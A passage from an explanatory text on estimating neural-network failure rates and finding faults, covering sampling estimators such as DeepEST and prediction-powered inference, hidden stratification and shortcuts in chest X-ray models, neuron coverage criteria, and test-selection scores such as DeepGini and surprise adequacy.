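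W is a group's share of the pool, p is its misprediction rate, n is the number of labels, and the sum runs over the groups. The standard error here is about 0.68 points. With 300 labels drawn at random from the whole pool, it would be √(0.026 × 0.974 / 300), or 0.92 points. Random sampling would need about 545 labels to reach 0.68, so grouping saves the tester 245 films and about 25 reader-hours.

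The best split would have been 106 uncertain films and 194 others instead of half and half, with a standard error of 0.65 points. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), so groups that are large or have mixed results get more. But a tester does not know the rates in advance and has to estimate them from the network's scores or a small pilot sample.

The estimate also depends heavily on the single misprediction among the confident films, which represents 60 in the pool. The estimate would have been 2.0% with no mispredictions in that group and 3.2% with two. The standard error is unreliable with so few mispredictions. One in 150 is compatible with a rate of up to 3.1% among the confident films, which would bring the overall estimate to about 4.8%.

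### Operational testing

In software engineering, *operational testing* estimates how reliable a program will be in use, rather than looking for as many errors as possible. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to neural networks in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. One of their examples is a hospital that wants to adopt a network trained abroad on someone else's scans. The hospital can easily collect scans from its own patients and machines, but labelling some of them may require a biopsy.

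Li and colleagues first tried grouping inputs by confidence. They put the 80% with the highest confidence in one group, the next 10% in a second and the last 10% in a third, then allocated 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels to these groups. On networks that read handwritten digits, the squared error of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling, so a fifth to two fifths of the labels would have been enough to match random sampling's error.

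They then trained networks on digits with swapped labels, such as every 8 labelled 0 and every 0 labelled 8, and tested them on correctly labelled digits. The squared error was about three to four times that of random sampling. A network trained this way is confidently wrong about 8s and 0s, so many of its mispredictions fall into the high-confidence group, where the tester has labelled few inputs. The weights still keep the estimate correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. This is a problem for a hospital testing a network trained elsewhere, because it doesn't yet know whether the network suits its own scans.

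As an alternative, Li and colleagues proposed choosing a sample that resembles the whole pool in the eyes of the network. They look at the last layer of neurons before the output and divide each neuron's range of values into 20 sections. P is the share of the pool that falls into a section and Q the share of the sample. For each neuron they calculate the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of shares match:

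−Σ P × log Q

The method starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that most lowers the average cross-entropy over all neurons, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The estimate is the unweighted misprediction rate in the sample.

In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering angles, this method needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random sampling, and it also worked for the networks with swapped labels. The saving was smallest, at about 30%, for a digit network that was right 98.7% of the time, which is the kind of network that needs the most labels to test.

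### DeepEST and its weights

If the network is good, a sample that resembles the pool contains few mispredictions, so developers learn little from its labels about how to improve the network. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, proposed DeepEST, a sampling method that favours inputs likely to be mispredicted and then corrects the estimate for that bias.

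DeepEST chooses one input at a time. The first is random. After that, with probability r, set to 0.8, it favours inputs that look likely to be wrong, because the network's confidence is low or because the input is unlike the training data. Otherwise it picks at random from the remaining pool, in case the suspicion is misplaced. The chance of choosing input i at a given step is:

q = r × (weight of i / total weight of all remaining inputs) + (1 − r) / (number of remaining inputs)

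The weights depend on the inputs chosen so far. If a chosen input looks suspicious enough, the weights linking it to other inputs become active, which lets the search move through clusters of likely mispredictions.

Each step also produces its own estimate of the misprediction rate in a pool of N inputs:

z = (mispredictions found so far + y/q) / N

Here y is 1 if the new input is a misprediction and 0 if it isn't. The final estimate is the average over all steps. Dividing by q makes a misprediction count for less if DeepEST was likely to choose it. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 images and DeepEST has found 5 mispredictions in 50 labels. If the next image had a 1 in 500 chance of selection and is mispredicted, z is (5 + 500)/10,000, or about 5%. If it is predicted correctly, z is 0.05%.

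The same formula can produce very large values. If the network is almost certain about an image, that image has practically no weight, so DeepEST can select it only through the random picks, with a chance of about 0.2/9,950, or 1 in 49,750. If the network gets that image wrong, z is nearly 500%. With a budget of 200 labels, this one image adds 2.5 percentage points to the final estimate. Such jumps balance out over many repetitions of the test, but not in the single run that a tester does.

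Guerriero and colleagues tried DeepEST on five combinations of network and image set, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions each. When guided by confidence, DeepEST found an average of 65 of the 132 mispredictions that one digit network made on 10,000 images, compared with 2.8 for random sampling and 2.0 for the cross-entropy method. In their summary, they claim that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many mispredictions as existing methods. The confidence version did so in three of the five combinations, but found only two to three times as many in the other two.

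The estimates were less consistent. A version guided by both confidence and distance from the training data had a smaller squared error than random sampling in three of the five combinations, by a factor of 17 in one of them, and a larger error in the other two. The version guided by confidence alone found the most mispredictions in all five, but in one its squared error was seven times that of random sampling.

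A small random sample can overstate a network's accuracy. Of 30 small random samples for a digit-recognition network with a true accuracy of 99.05%, 18 contained no misprediction and so gave an accuracy of 100%. A tester can avoid this error by reporting the 3/n bound instead, which allows a misprediction rate of up to 6% after 50 tests with no misprediction.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a later paper by the same team, compared eight sampling methods, including DeepEST and the cross-entropy method, on nine image classifiers and two steering networks, with budgets from 50 to 800 labels. Random sampling within groups was best for precision, ranking among the top three methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. Plain random sampling did so in 12, the cross-entropy method in four and DeepEST in none. Many of the differences between the leading methods were not statistically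 significant.

For a tester who wants both a precise estimate and some mispredictions to study, Guerriero and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme that also ranked well. It gives every input a fixed chance π of selection, proportional to how suspicious it looks, and estimates the rate as:

(1/(nN)) × Σ y/π

Guided by confidence and given 200 labels on digits, this scheme found about 70 mispredictions, compared with 80 for DeepEST, 38 for sampling within groups and 15 for plain random sampling. But the nine classifiers were only 57% to 95% accurate, so these rankings may not hold for a network that is wrong on one image in 1,000.

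### Many machine verdicts and a few human ones

Sampling methods use the machine only to decide what people label. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) also uses its answers. A second program judges the network's output on a large number N of unlabelled images, giving a verdict f of 1 for wrong and 0 for right. People then judge a random sample of n further images, which the program judges too, and their verdicts y show how far the program is off:

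estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

The first sum runs over the unlabelled images and the second over the ones people judged. Suppose the program flags the X-ray classifier as wrong on 3% of 10,000 unlabelled films. On 300 other films, which people have judged, it wrongly reports three mispredictions and misses two. The correction is (2 − 3)/300, or −0.33 percentage points, and the estimate is 2.67%. The correction keeps the estimate right on average, however inaccurate the program is.

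How much the program helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is:

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

In the example, the standard error is 0.76 points, compared with 0.93 for the 300 human verdicts alone. If the program disagreed with the readers on 5% of the films, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, which is worse than using the human verdicts alone. When mispredictions are rare, a program used this way helps only if it disagrees with people less often than the network under test is wrong. Such a program may be hard to find for a network that errs on 1% of films.

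A later version, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), limits the damage by multiplying the program's verdicts by a factor λ:

estimate = (1/n) Σ y + λ × ((1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ f)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the program. The data determine which value in between gives the smallest variance. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combined this approach with unequal sampling. People label more of the images on which the program is uncertain, and the estimate divides each correction by that image's chance of being chosen.

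A team could also skip the human verdicts and rely on the program's alone, which allows continuous monitoring at almost no cost. Guerriero (2022) compared the two approaches in *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers* and found that estimates based on human labels cost more but were closer to the true accuracy.

### Shifted inputs, dependent frames and new software

Every formula so far assumes that the test images come from the same mix as the images in use. Guerriero cites earlier research in which the accuracy of image networks dropped by up to 15% on completely new data. Labelling more test images can't correct for such a difference, because it only makes the estimated failure rate more precise for the mix those images came from.

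If the mix has changed in a known way, a tester can reweight the old results. Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020), in *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, sort old and new inputs into groups of similar ones. Each old test input then gets this weight:

w = (group's share of the new inputs) / (group's share of the test set)

Suppose night scenes make up 10% of the pedestrian detector's test images but 40% of the images it processes in use. Each night image then gets a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of 0.67. If the detector is wrong on 1% of day images and 5% of night images, the weighting raises its measured failure rate from 1.4% to 2.6% without any new labels.

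Taskazan and colleagues combined reweighting with predictions from the network's confidence and a few new labels, and report that this reduced labelling effort by 80% to 100%. But they created the shifts themselves, by dividing up two tables of bank data and one set of clothing pictures. Reweighting also assumes that the detector is as good on the new night images as on the old ones. If the new nights are rainy and the old ones were dry, the 5% no longer holds. Reweighting is impossible if the test set has no night images.

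Dependence between images is easier to overlook. Thirty thousand frames could be 300 video clips of 100 frames each, and neighbouring frames tend to share their mispredictions. If m is the number of frames per clip and ρ the correlation between mispredictions within a clip, the number of independent images to which the frames are equivalent is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames provide about as much information as 594 independent images. If the network makes no errors on them, the test supports a failure rate below 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent images would support. The remedy is to draw clips at random and label one or two frames from each. The same applies to multiple films of one patient.

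Labelled images can be reused to test new software, but miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the next one. Waymo took 89 days to replace the release whose cars drove past school buses. At two million miles a week, a release that lasted that long would cover about 25 million miles, less than a tenth of the 275 million. Adding up the miles of eleven releases to reach that total assumes that none of them made the cars worse, but the school-bus release shows that one can.

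Labelled images remain more useful after an update, because the tester can run the new network on them and compare its outputs with the same labels. This works even for a sample chosen using the old network's confidence, if the tester has recorded each image's chance of selection. The sampling weights calculated from those chances remain correct, though the sample may save fewer labels because the new network may be uncertain about different images. But if the developers have trained the new network on the mispredictions that the test uncovered, as DeepEST's designers intend, those images can no longer serve as a test, and the tester has to label new ones.

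## Why faults in a neural network are hard to find

A failure rate measures how often a hospital's classifier is wrong, but to repair the classifier, developers need to know what its wrong outputs have in common. They may not find the cause even from a large set of mispredictions, whereas in ordinary code one wrong output is often enough.

### No line to blame

Suppose a sorting routine drops the last number of every list with an odd length. This breaks a written rule that every number in the input must appear in the output. A programmer can step through the code with one such list, find the line that stops counting too early and fix it. Rerunning the old tests then shows whether the fix broke anything they check.

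If a pedestrian detector misses a woman in a wheelchair, a developer can step through its calculation but will find only millions of multiplications and additions, all done correctly. The same weights also helped to produce the detector's correct results, so the error can't be attributed to any single weight. The developer also has no written rule for recognising a pedestrian to check the calculation against. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), who present *DeepGD*, a method for choosing test images, explain that researchers often count mispredictions because a network has no explicit decision logic in which to look for their cause.

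The usual repair is to retrain the network on more images of the kind it got wrong, but this changes weights that the network also uses for everything else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, added between 50 and 200 newly labelled test inputs to the training data of several networks and measured accuracy on the remaining test inputs. One steering network's accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points from 98.4%. A detector of malicious Android apps, tested on apps from later years than its training data, lost between 2 and 5 points. On a test set in which half the images were deliberately distorted to mislead the steering network, its accuracy started at 56% and rose by 27 to 29 points after the same procedure.

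After a repair, the tester has to rerun the whole labelled test set and compare results for each kind of image, because overall accuracy could rise even if the repaired network mispredicts some images that the old version got right.

### Eight conditions make 65,536 scenes

Many faults appear only under certain conditions. Suppose eight factors describe a street scene: light, weather, background, and the pedestrian's distance, clothing, posture, direction of movement and visibility behind other objects. With four values for each factor, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Drawing boxes on one image of each combination would take about 2,300 hours at the 2.1 minutes per image calculated earlier.

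Finding the images that reveal a fault may be harder than labelling them. If a fault appears only when three independent conditions occur together, and each condition occurs in 5% of images, then on average only one image in 8,000 has all three.

*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of scenes by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors appears together in at least one scene. The eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 combinations of values, which makes 448 pairs of values. Each scene covers 28 of them, so at least 16 scenes are needed, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

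Testers who use a pairwise plan assume that most failures require no more than two particular conditions. This example has 3,584 possible three-factor combinations of values. Each scene contains 56 of them, so 30 scenes cover at most 1,680, or 47%. For four-factor combinations, the share is at most 12%. The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe was crossing at night, away from a crosswalk, with a bicycle. A pairwise plan could include every pair of these conditions without including all three in one scene.

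Pairwise testing also works less well for networks because they often fail on only some of the inputs that meet the same conditions. A faulty line of code usually gives the wrong result whenever its conditions are met, but a detector might miss 30% of the people standing in fog at dusk, so a single such image has a 70% chance of passing. The tester needs nine different images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, since 0.7⁹ is about 4%. If an image fails, the cause could be any of the 28 pairs of conditions in it, or something not on the list of factors.

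Testers can also measure the effects of one or two conditions and use them to predict the effects of larger combinations. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) starts with the simplest case, in which conditions act independently. If a network is right on 90% of images with altered contrast, 80% of rescaled images and 70% of blurred images, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of images with all three changes. With eight factors, each with one normal value and three others, a tester who changed at most two factors at a time would measure 277 combinations instead of 65,536.

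Conditions are not always independent, though. For example, Arif and colleagues describe a lane detector that copes with fog and with motion blur but fails when both are present. They therefore trained a second program on the network's results for single distortions and pairs, then used it to predict the network's accuracy under three distortions at once. Across four image tasks and one text task, more than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, although this count includes the combinations the program had learned from. The predictions are accurate enough to find combinations under which a network does badly, but far too coarse to confirm a failure rate of 1%. The method also requires software that can add the condition to an existing image, and adding a wheelchair is harder than adding blur.

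### How an average hides a fault

A test set can include images that trigger a fault and still not expose it, because even a very high error rate on a small group of images barely raises the overall error rate.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of them in wheelchairs. The detector misses 40 of those 50 and 100 of the others, so its overall miss rate is 1.4%. The miss rate for wheelchair users is 80%, but fixing the fault completely would lower the overall rate only to 1%. A tester who accepts overall miss rates of up to 2% would pass the detector.

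Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples is a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a randomly chosen one without. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

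The network's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist checked which of the films with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The AUC was 0.94 for films with a drain and 0.77 for films without one. Most of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which raised the overall AUC. The network therefore did worse on patients without a drain, who need it more because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated.

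The labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed, so nobody could have calculated the two results without going back to the films. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Testers can list the important ones in advance and label them, check what the mispredicted images have in common, or have a program cluster the images. The first is the most dependable for groups that a specialist can think of. But each group needs enough cases of its own, so the 385 true cases calculated earlier would all have to be collapsed lungs without a drain.

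Newer networks have the same problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested chest X-ray models trained on films paired with written reports. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, especially in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups, such as Black women. These groups were easier to check than patients without a drain, because hospitals record age, sex and often race.

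### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In hidden stratification, the test set contains the mispredictions, but the average hides them. In *shortcut learning*, a network gets the right answers by relying on a pattern that holds only in the images used to develop and test it, so the test set contains few mispredictions.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network can be less accurate on X-rays from hospitals it wasn't trained on. The study used about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on other X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

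About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays, so a network could do well by recognising where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two institutions. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so a large part of the network's AUC of 0.931 could have come from recognising the hospital.

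*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a similar weakness in networks that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In the public data that developers used, X-rays with and without the disease often came from different sources. The networks were almost perfect on held-out X-rays from those sources but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks' output depended not only on the lungs but also on text markers at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

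The leading general-purpose models of 2025 still took shortcuts of another kind. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models on medical benchmark questions with the accompanying images removed. The models often still chose the right answer, so a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. The study used exam-style questions, and its results don't carry over directly to networks trained only to read X-rays or to models released since.

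To find a shortcut, a tester has to break the link between the shortcut and the answer. One way is to use films from a hospital that had no part in development, provided that the same link doesn't exist there. If that hospital also inserts drains in most patients with a collapsed lung, the X-ray classifier would again get a misleadingly high score. The tester can also cover the markers or other parts of the film and see whether the scores change, but this only works for parts the tester already suspects.

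### Grouping mispredictions into faults

Once a test has produced mispredictions, the tester can try to work out how many faults caused them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compare two sets of ten test inputs. The network gets seven wrong in the first set, but several of those inputs are nearly the same. It gets four wrong in the second, each because of a different fault. The first set has the higher misprediction rate, but developers would learn more from the second.

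Researchers estimate the number of faults in three steps:

1. A separate network, already trained on a large collection of photographs, turns each mispredicted image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues add the correct class and the class that the network under test gave.
2. Another program shortens these lists, which can contain thousands of numbers, while trying to keep similar images close together.
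3. A clustering program looks for places where many images lie close together, and each dense group counts as one fault. The programs that researchers commonly use, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, leave isolated images out of every group.

With this estimate, Aghababaeyan and colleagues define a fault detection rate for a set S of selected tests:

FDR = (faults revealed by S) / min(number of tests in S, faults revealed by the whole pool)

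If the pool contains four faults and ten tests reveal all four, the rate is 4/4, or 100%. If three tests reveal one, the rate is 1/3, because three tests could reveal at most three. Calculating the rate requires the number of faults in the pool, which a researcher can count in an experiment where every label is already available, but which is unknown to a tester with an unlabelled pool.

The number of clusters depends heavily on the programs used. Zhang and colleagues scored several combinations from −1 to 1 on how compact and well separated their clusters were. For mispredicted film reviews, features from one language model scored 0.92 and those from another scored 0.11. The combination they used for images scored 0.69 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.47 on driving images from Udacity, an online school that ran a self-driving car project.

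Well-separated clusters do not necessarily have different causes, so Zhang and colleagues also tested them by retraining. For each dataset, they picked three clusters at random, retrained a network on 85% of one cluster, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. If a cluster represents one fault, retraining should cure that fault and leave the others mostly as they were. These are the average gains in accuracy:

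| Dataset | Held-out members of the same cluster | Other clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 67 points | 21 points |
| Udacity driving images | 87 points | 19 points |
| Android apps | 81 points | 32 points |
| Film reviews | 79 points | 16 points |

The results of Zhang and colleagues support the claim that images in a cluster have more in common with each other than with images in other clusters. This is weaker than their conclusion that each cluster represents a unique fault. Retraining on one cluster also corrected a good number of mispredictions in others, which would not happen if every cluster had a separate cause. The held-out images may have been very similar to the ones used for retraining, especially in the driving data, where neighbouring frames show almost the same road. A network can learn to handle near-copies and still have the underlying weakness. The sample was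 also small, with three clusters per dataset, checked on one network each.

Clusters are most useful to testers for organising the search. A tester can look at five images from each of 20 clusters instead of all 1,000 mispredictions, and may notice that one cluster consists of people in wheelchairs. Clustering can miss rare faults, because one or two mispredictions do not form a dense group. The features used for clustering also come from a network trained on everyday photographs, so they may not capture a chest drain or a faint line at the edge of a lung.

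### Neuron coverage and its successors

Clustering starts from mispredictions, so it needs labelled images. A *coverage criterion* measures how much of a program, network or input space a set of tests has exercised. Researchers hoped that such a measure would show, without labels, which parts of a network remained untested.

The idea comes from ordinary software. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, and a fault in a line that no test runs will stay hidden. This measure is useless for a network, since almost any image runs the same lines of code. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead:

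neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test) / (all neurons)

In three networks that classify handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. On the view that the remaining neurons represent behaviour the test set never triggered, a tester should look for images that activate them.

High neuron coverage can be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that wrong behaviour in unusual cases could still be found after that. Coverage depends on the network and on the activation threshold, which the tester chooses.

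Later criteria divide the behaviour of a network more finely. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, describe dozens of them, including these:

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides the range of outputs that each neuron had on the training data into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 and k is 5, test outputs of 1, 3 and 9 cover three of its five sections.
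- *Neuron boundary coverage* counts outputs outside that range, such as 12 or −1.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.
- *Surprise coverage* measures how much the network's internal response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data, divides this scale into sections and counts how many the tests reach.
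- *Path coverage* follows sequences of neurons through several layers, much as a tester of ordinary code follows a route through its branches.

A 2023 criterion called NLC (NeuraL Coverage) measures how widely neuron outputs vary over the test set and how the outputs of different neurons in a layer vary together. It uses no thresholds or sections. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a measure of variation can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did.

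To avoid this, NLC ignores any test that would lower its value, so the result depends on the order of the tests. In the same example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final value of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

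Early experiments seemed to show that high coverage helps find faults, but many of them generated tests by altering images to make the network fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this search for failures, more than the high coverage, probably explains the faults found. Images altered to mislead a network turned up almost everywhere in the space that the criteria divide, while natural images were very sparse. According to Guo and colleagues, the same research found no significant correlation between coverage and the misprediction rate on natural images.

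Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, examined whether higher neuron coverage produces better tests. They took existing algorithms that alter images to mislead a network and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. Higher coverage led to fewer mispredictions and less natural images, and the network's outputs on these images were more concentrated in a few classes.

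This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating images. It is weaker evidence about using coverage to measure a set of ordinary photographs, as a tester with a fixed test pool would. The main difficulty there is that a larger test set almost always activates more neurons and contains more mispredictions, so coverage and the number of mispredictions rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated.

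Researchers have since compared test sets of equal size with different shares of misleading images. In one comparison that Guo and colleagues describe, surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but coverage under criteria based on neuron outputs did not. Neuron coverage did rise with the number of classes in the test set, mainly when there were few classes. A tester might therefore use it to notice that a set of digits contains no 7s, but if the images are labeled, counting the labels would show the same thing.

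Coverage has not been a good guide to repair either. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and others, who generated images to raise coverage and retrained networks on them. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not improve to match, and an ordinary algorithm for misleading networks was more effective than the coverage-guided one.

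In the 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues still support coverage-guided testing, though they acknowledge that higher coverage does not necessarily find more errors and that its value as a sign of sufficient testing has come "under serious scrutiny". They want new criteria tied to what the tester is trying to establish, such as whether tests have reached the inputs on which the network has low confidence. They call coverage-guided testing "a cornerstone of quality assurance", which is hard to reconcile with the experiments they review. Of the 89 papers, 64 used MNIST, so most of the evidence on either side comes at least partly from small pictures of digits rather than from street scenes or medical scans.

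A carmaker that reports 95% neuron coverage for a pedestrian detector has said very little about how many faults remain. It would give much more information by listing the conditions in the test set, with the number of images and mispredictions for each.

### Images that no camera would produce

Photographs of rare conditions are hard to collect, so testers often alter existing photographs or use an image generator. The network may then fail on a picture that would never occur in use, or on one whose correct answer has changed. If a program adds so much fog to a street scene that nobody could see the pedestrian, a detector's failure to find the pedestrian is not a useful misprediction. The utility pole with umbrellas, described earlier, is another invalid test.

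Guo and colleagues report that 18 of the studies they reviewed checked validity automatically and 18 had people look at the images. The simplest automatic check measures how much the pixels have changed. A common measure is the square root of the summed squared changes:

distance = √(Σ (new pixel value − old pixel value)²)

A tester can reject images that are too far from the original, but can tell little from the distance about what has changed. In a picture of 100 × 100 pixels, changing every pixel by 2 brightness levels out of 255 gives a Euclidean distance of 200, and nobody would notice. Changing only 16 pixels by 50 levels also gives 200, and those pixels might be the whole head of a distant pedestrian or part of the faint line that reveals a collapsed lung.

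Other checks compare the structure of the two images, or test whether a collection of generated images resembles a collection of real ones. The second kind can show that a generator's images are generally realistic but can miss individual bad ones. Testers can also use camera specifications. Arif and colleagues note that a camera's focal range might limit how much zoom a test should apply, and a tester could set limits for blur and brightness in the same way.

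A generated test image needs a correct label as well as a realistic appearance. A 2023 study by Riccio and others, summarised by Guo and colleagues, compared several generators using automatic checks and human judges. The generators often produced valid inputs but frequently failed to preserve the correct label. For example, a program may alter an image of a 4 so that it becomes a 9, which is still a valid digit. If the test still expects a 4, it records a misprediction when the network correctly answers 9. The automatic checks generally agreed with the human judges but had trouble with complex datasets and with unusual but valid images.

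Testers generate images to obtain unusual but valid ones, which automatic validity checks can wrongly reject. A strict check may discard a realistic picture of a person in a wheelchair in heavy rain, while a loose one accepts meaningless pictures. Combining distortions makes the problem worse, since an image may be clear enough with fog, darkness or blur alone but unrecognisable with all three.

For street scenes, people can judge most generated images at little cost, and they need to check only those on which the network appears to fail. If a person examines 200 apparent mispredictions and rejects 60, the other 140 are worth grouping into faults. For chest films, a radiologist has to decide whether the film could have come from a real patient and whether it still shows a collapsed lung. Checking a generated film may therefore cost as much as labelling a real one.

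## Choosing which inputs to label when the aim is to find faults

People have to check altered and generated images, so a tester who already holds a large pool of real ones may prefer to search that pool. The difficulty is that a good network gets most real images right. If the chest X-ray classifier is wrong on 2% of 10,000 films, 300 films chosen at random will contain about six mispredictions, probably too few to group into faults. *Test selection* methods try to get more mispredictions out of the same 300 labels, usually in four steps:

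1. Run the network on every image in the pool and give each image a score that should be higher if the network is likely to be wrong.
2. Sort the images by score and have people label them from the top.
3. Stop when the labelling budget runs out, or when new labels reveal too few mispredictions to be worth their cost.
4. Examine the mispredictions for common causes, for example by clustering them.

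The scoring needs no labels. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) point out in *DeepGini* that a team that labels inputs in order of score gets the most from its work even if it has to stop early. This depends on whether the score ranks mispredictions near the top.

### DeepGini

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. Feng and colleagues' score is high when the probabilities are similar:

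score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here n is the number of classes. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, the highest possible with two classes. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0198. DeepGini uses only these outputs, so a hospital that has bought a network can apply the method without access to the weights or the training data.

DeepGini's formula needs a small change for the X-ray classifier. If the hospital flags every film that scores above 0.2 for collapsed lung, the doubtful decisions are the ones near 0.2, but DeepGini ranks films that score 0.5 highest. A tester should instead rank films by how close their scores are to the hospital's threshold.

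DeepGini gives low priority to mistakes that a network makes with high confidence. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is crossing the street, and the pedestrian detector gives her part of the image a probability of 0.99 for background and 0.01 for pedestrian. The score is 0.0198, so people will label the image only after almost all the others. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, warn that such probabilities do not reliably measure how likely a network is to be right. In their example, a network classifies a picture of an ostrich as a panda with 99% confidence after someone makes tiny changes to it.

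They also tried measuring uncertainty another way, by running the network up to 100 times on the same image with randomly chosen neurons switched off each time. If the outputs vary a lot, the image goes near the top of the list for labelling. This also works for networks that output a number instead of a class, such as one they tested that estimated how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centre line.

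To judge a ranking, researchers plot the share of mispredictions found against the share of images labelled and measure the area under the curve. A random order gives about 0.5. Byun and colleagues report areas between 0.749 and 0.948 for the scores they compared. Shen and colleagues measured 0.849 with DeepGini and 0.502 with a random order for a network that classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The network was wrong on 12% of the images, so a perfect order would have given 0.94.

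These results show that confidence helps find most mispredictions, but not that it finds the most dangerous ones. The area counts every misprediction equally and barely changes if a few confident ones remain at the bottom of the ranking.

### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) expect a network to make more errors on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their score, *surprise adequacy*, measures this difference using the network's neurons rather than its final output. It compares the *activation trace* of a new image, which is the list of neuron outputs for that image, with the traces of the training images.

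The distance-based version takes four steps:

1. Record the trace of every training image.
2. Record the trace of the new image and note the class that the network gives it.
3. Find the training image of that class with the closest trace, and measure the distance a between the two traces.
4. From that training image, measure the distance b to the closest trace of any other class.

surprise = a / b

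Suppose the X-ray classifier does not flag a film. The film's trace is 6 away from the closest trace of an unflagged training film, which is 4 away from the closest trace of a flagged one. The surprise is 6/4, or 1.5. If the film were only 1 away from the same training film, its surprise would be 0.25. Dividing by b, the second distance, accounts for how near the other class is, since a distance of 6 matters less if the classes are 100 apart.

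A second, likelihood-based version estimates the density of training traces around the new one and takes the negative natural logarithm of that density. A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. This version doesn't need classes, so it also works for a network that outputs a steering angle.

The surprise score has an advantage over DeepGini because it can be high even when the network is confidently wrong. For example, a detector may give a wheelchair user a probability of 0.99 for background although her activation trace is far from that of any background in the training images. But if the network's layers produce much the same trace for her as for a parked bicycle, both scores will be low and neither method will select her image for labelling.

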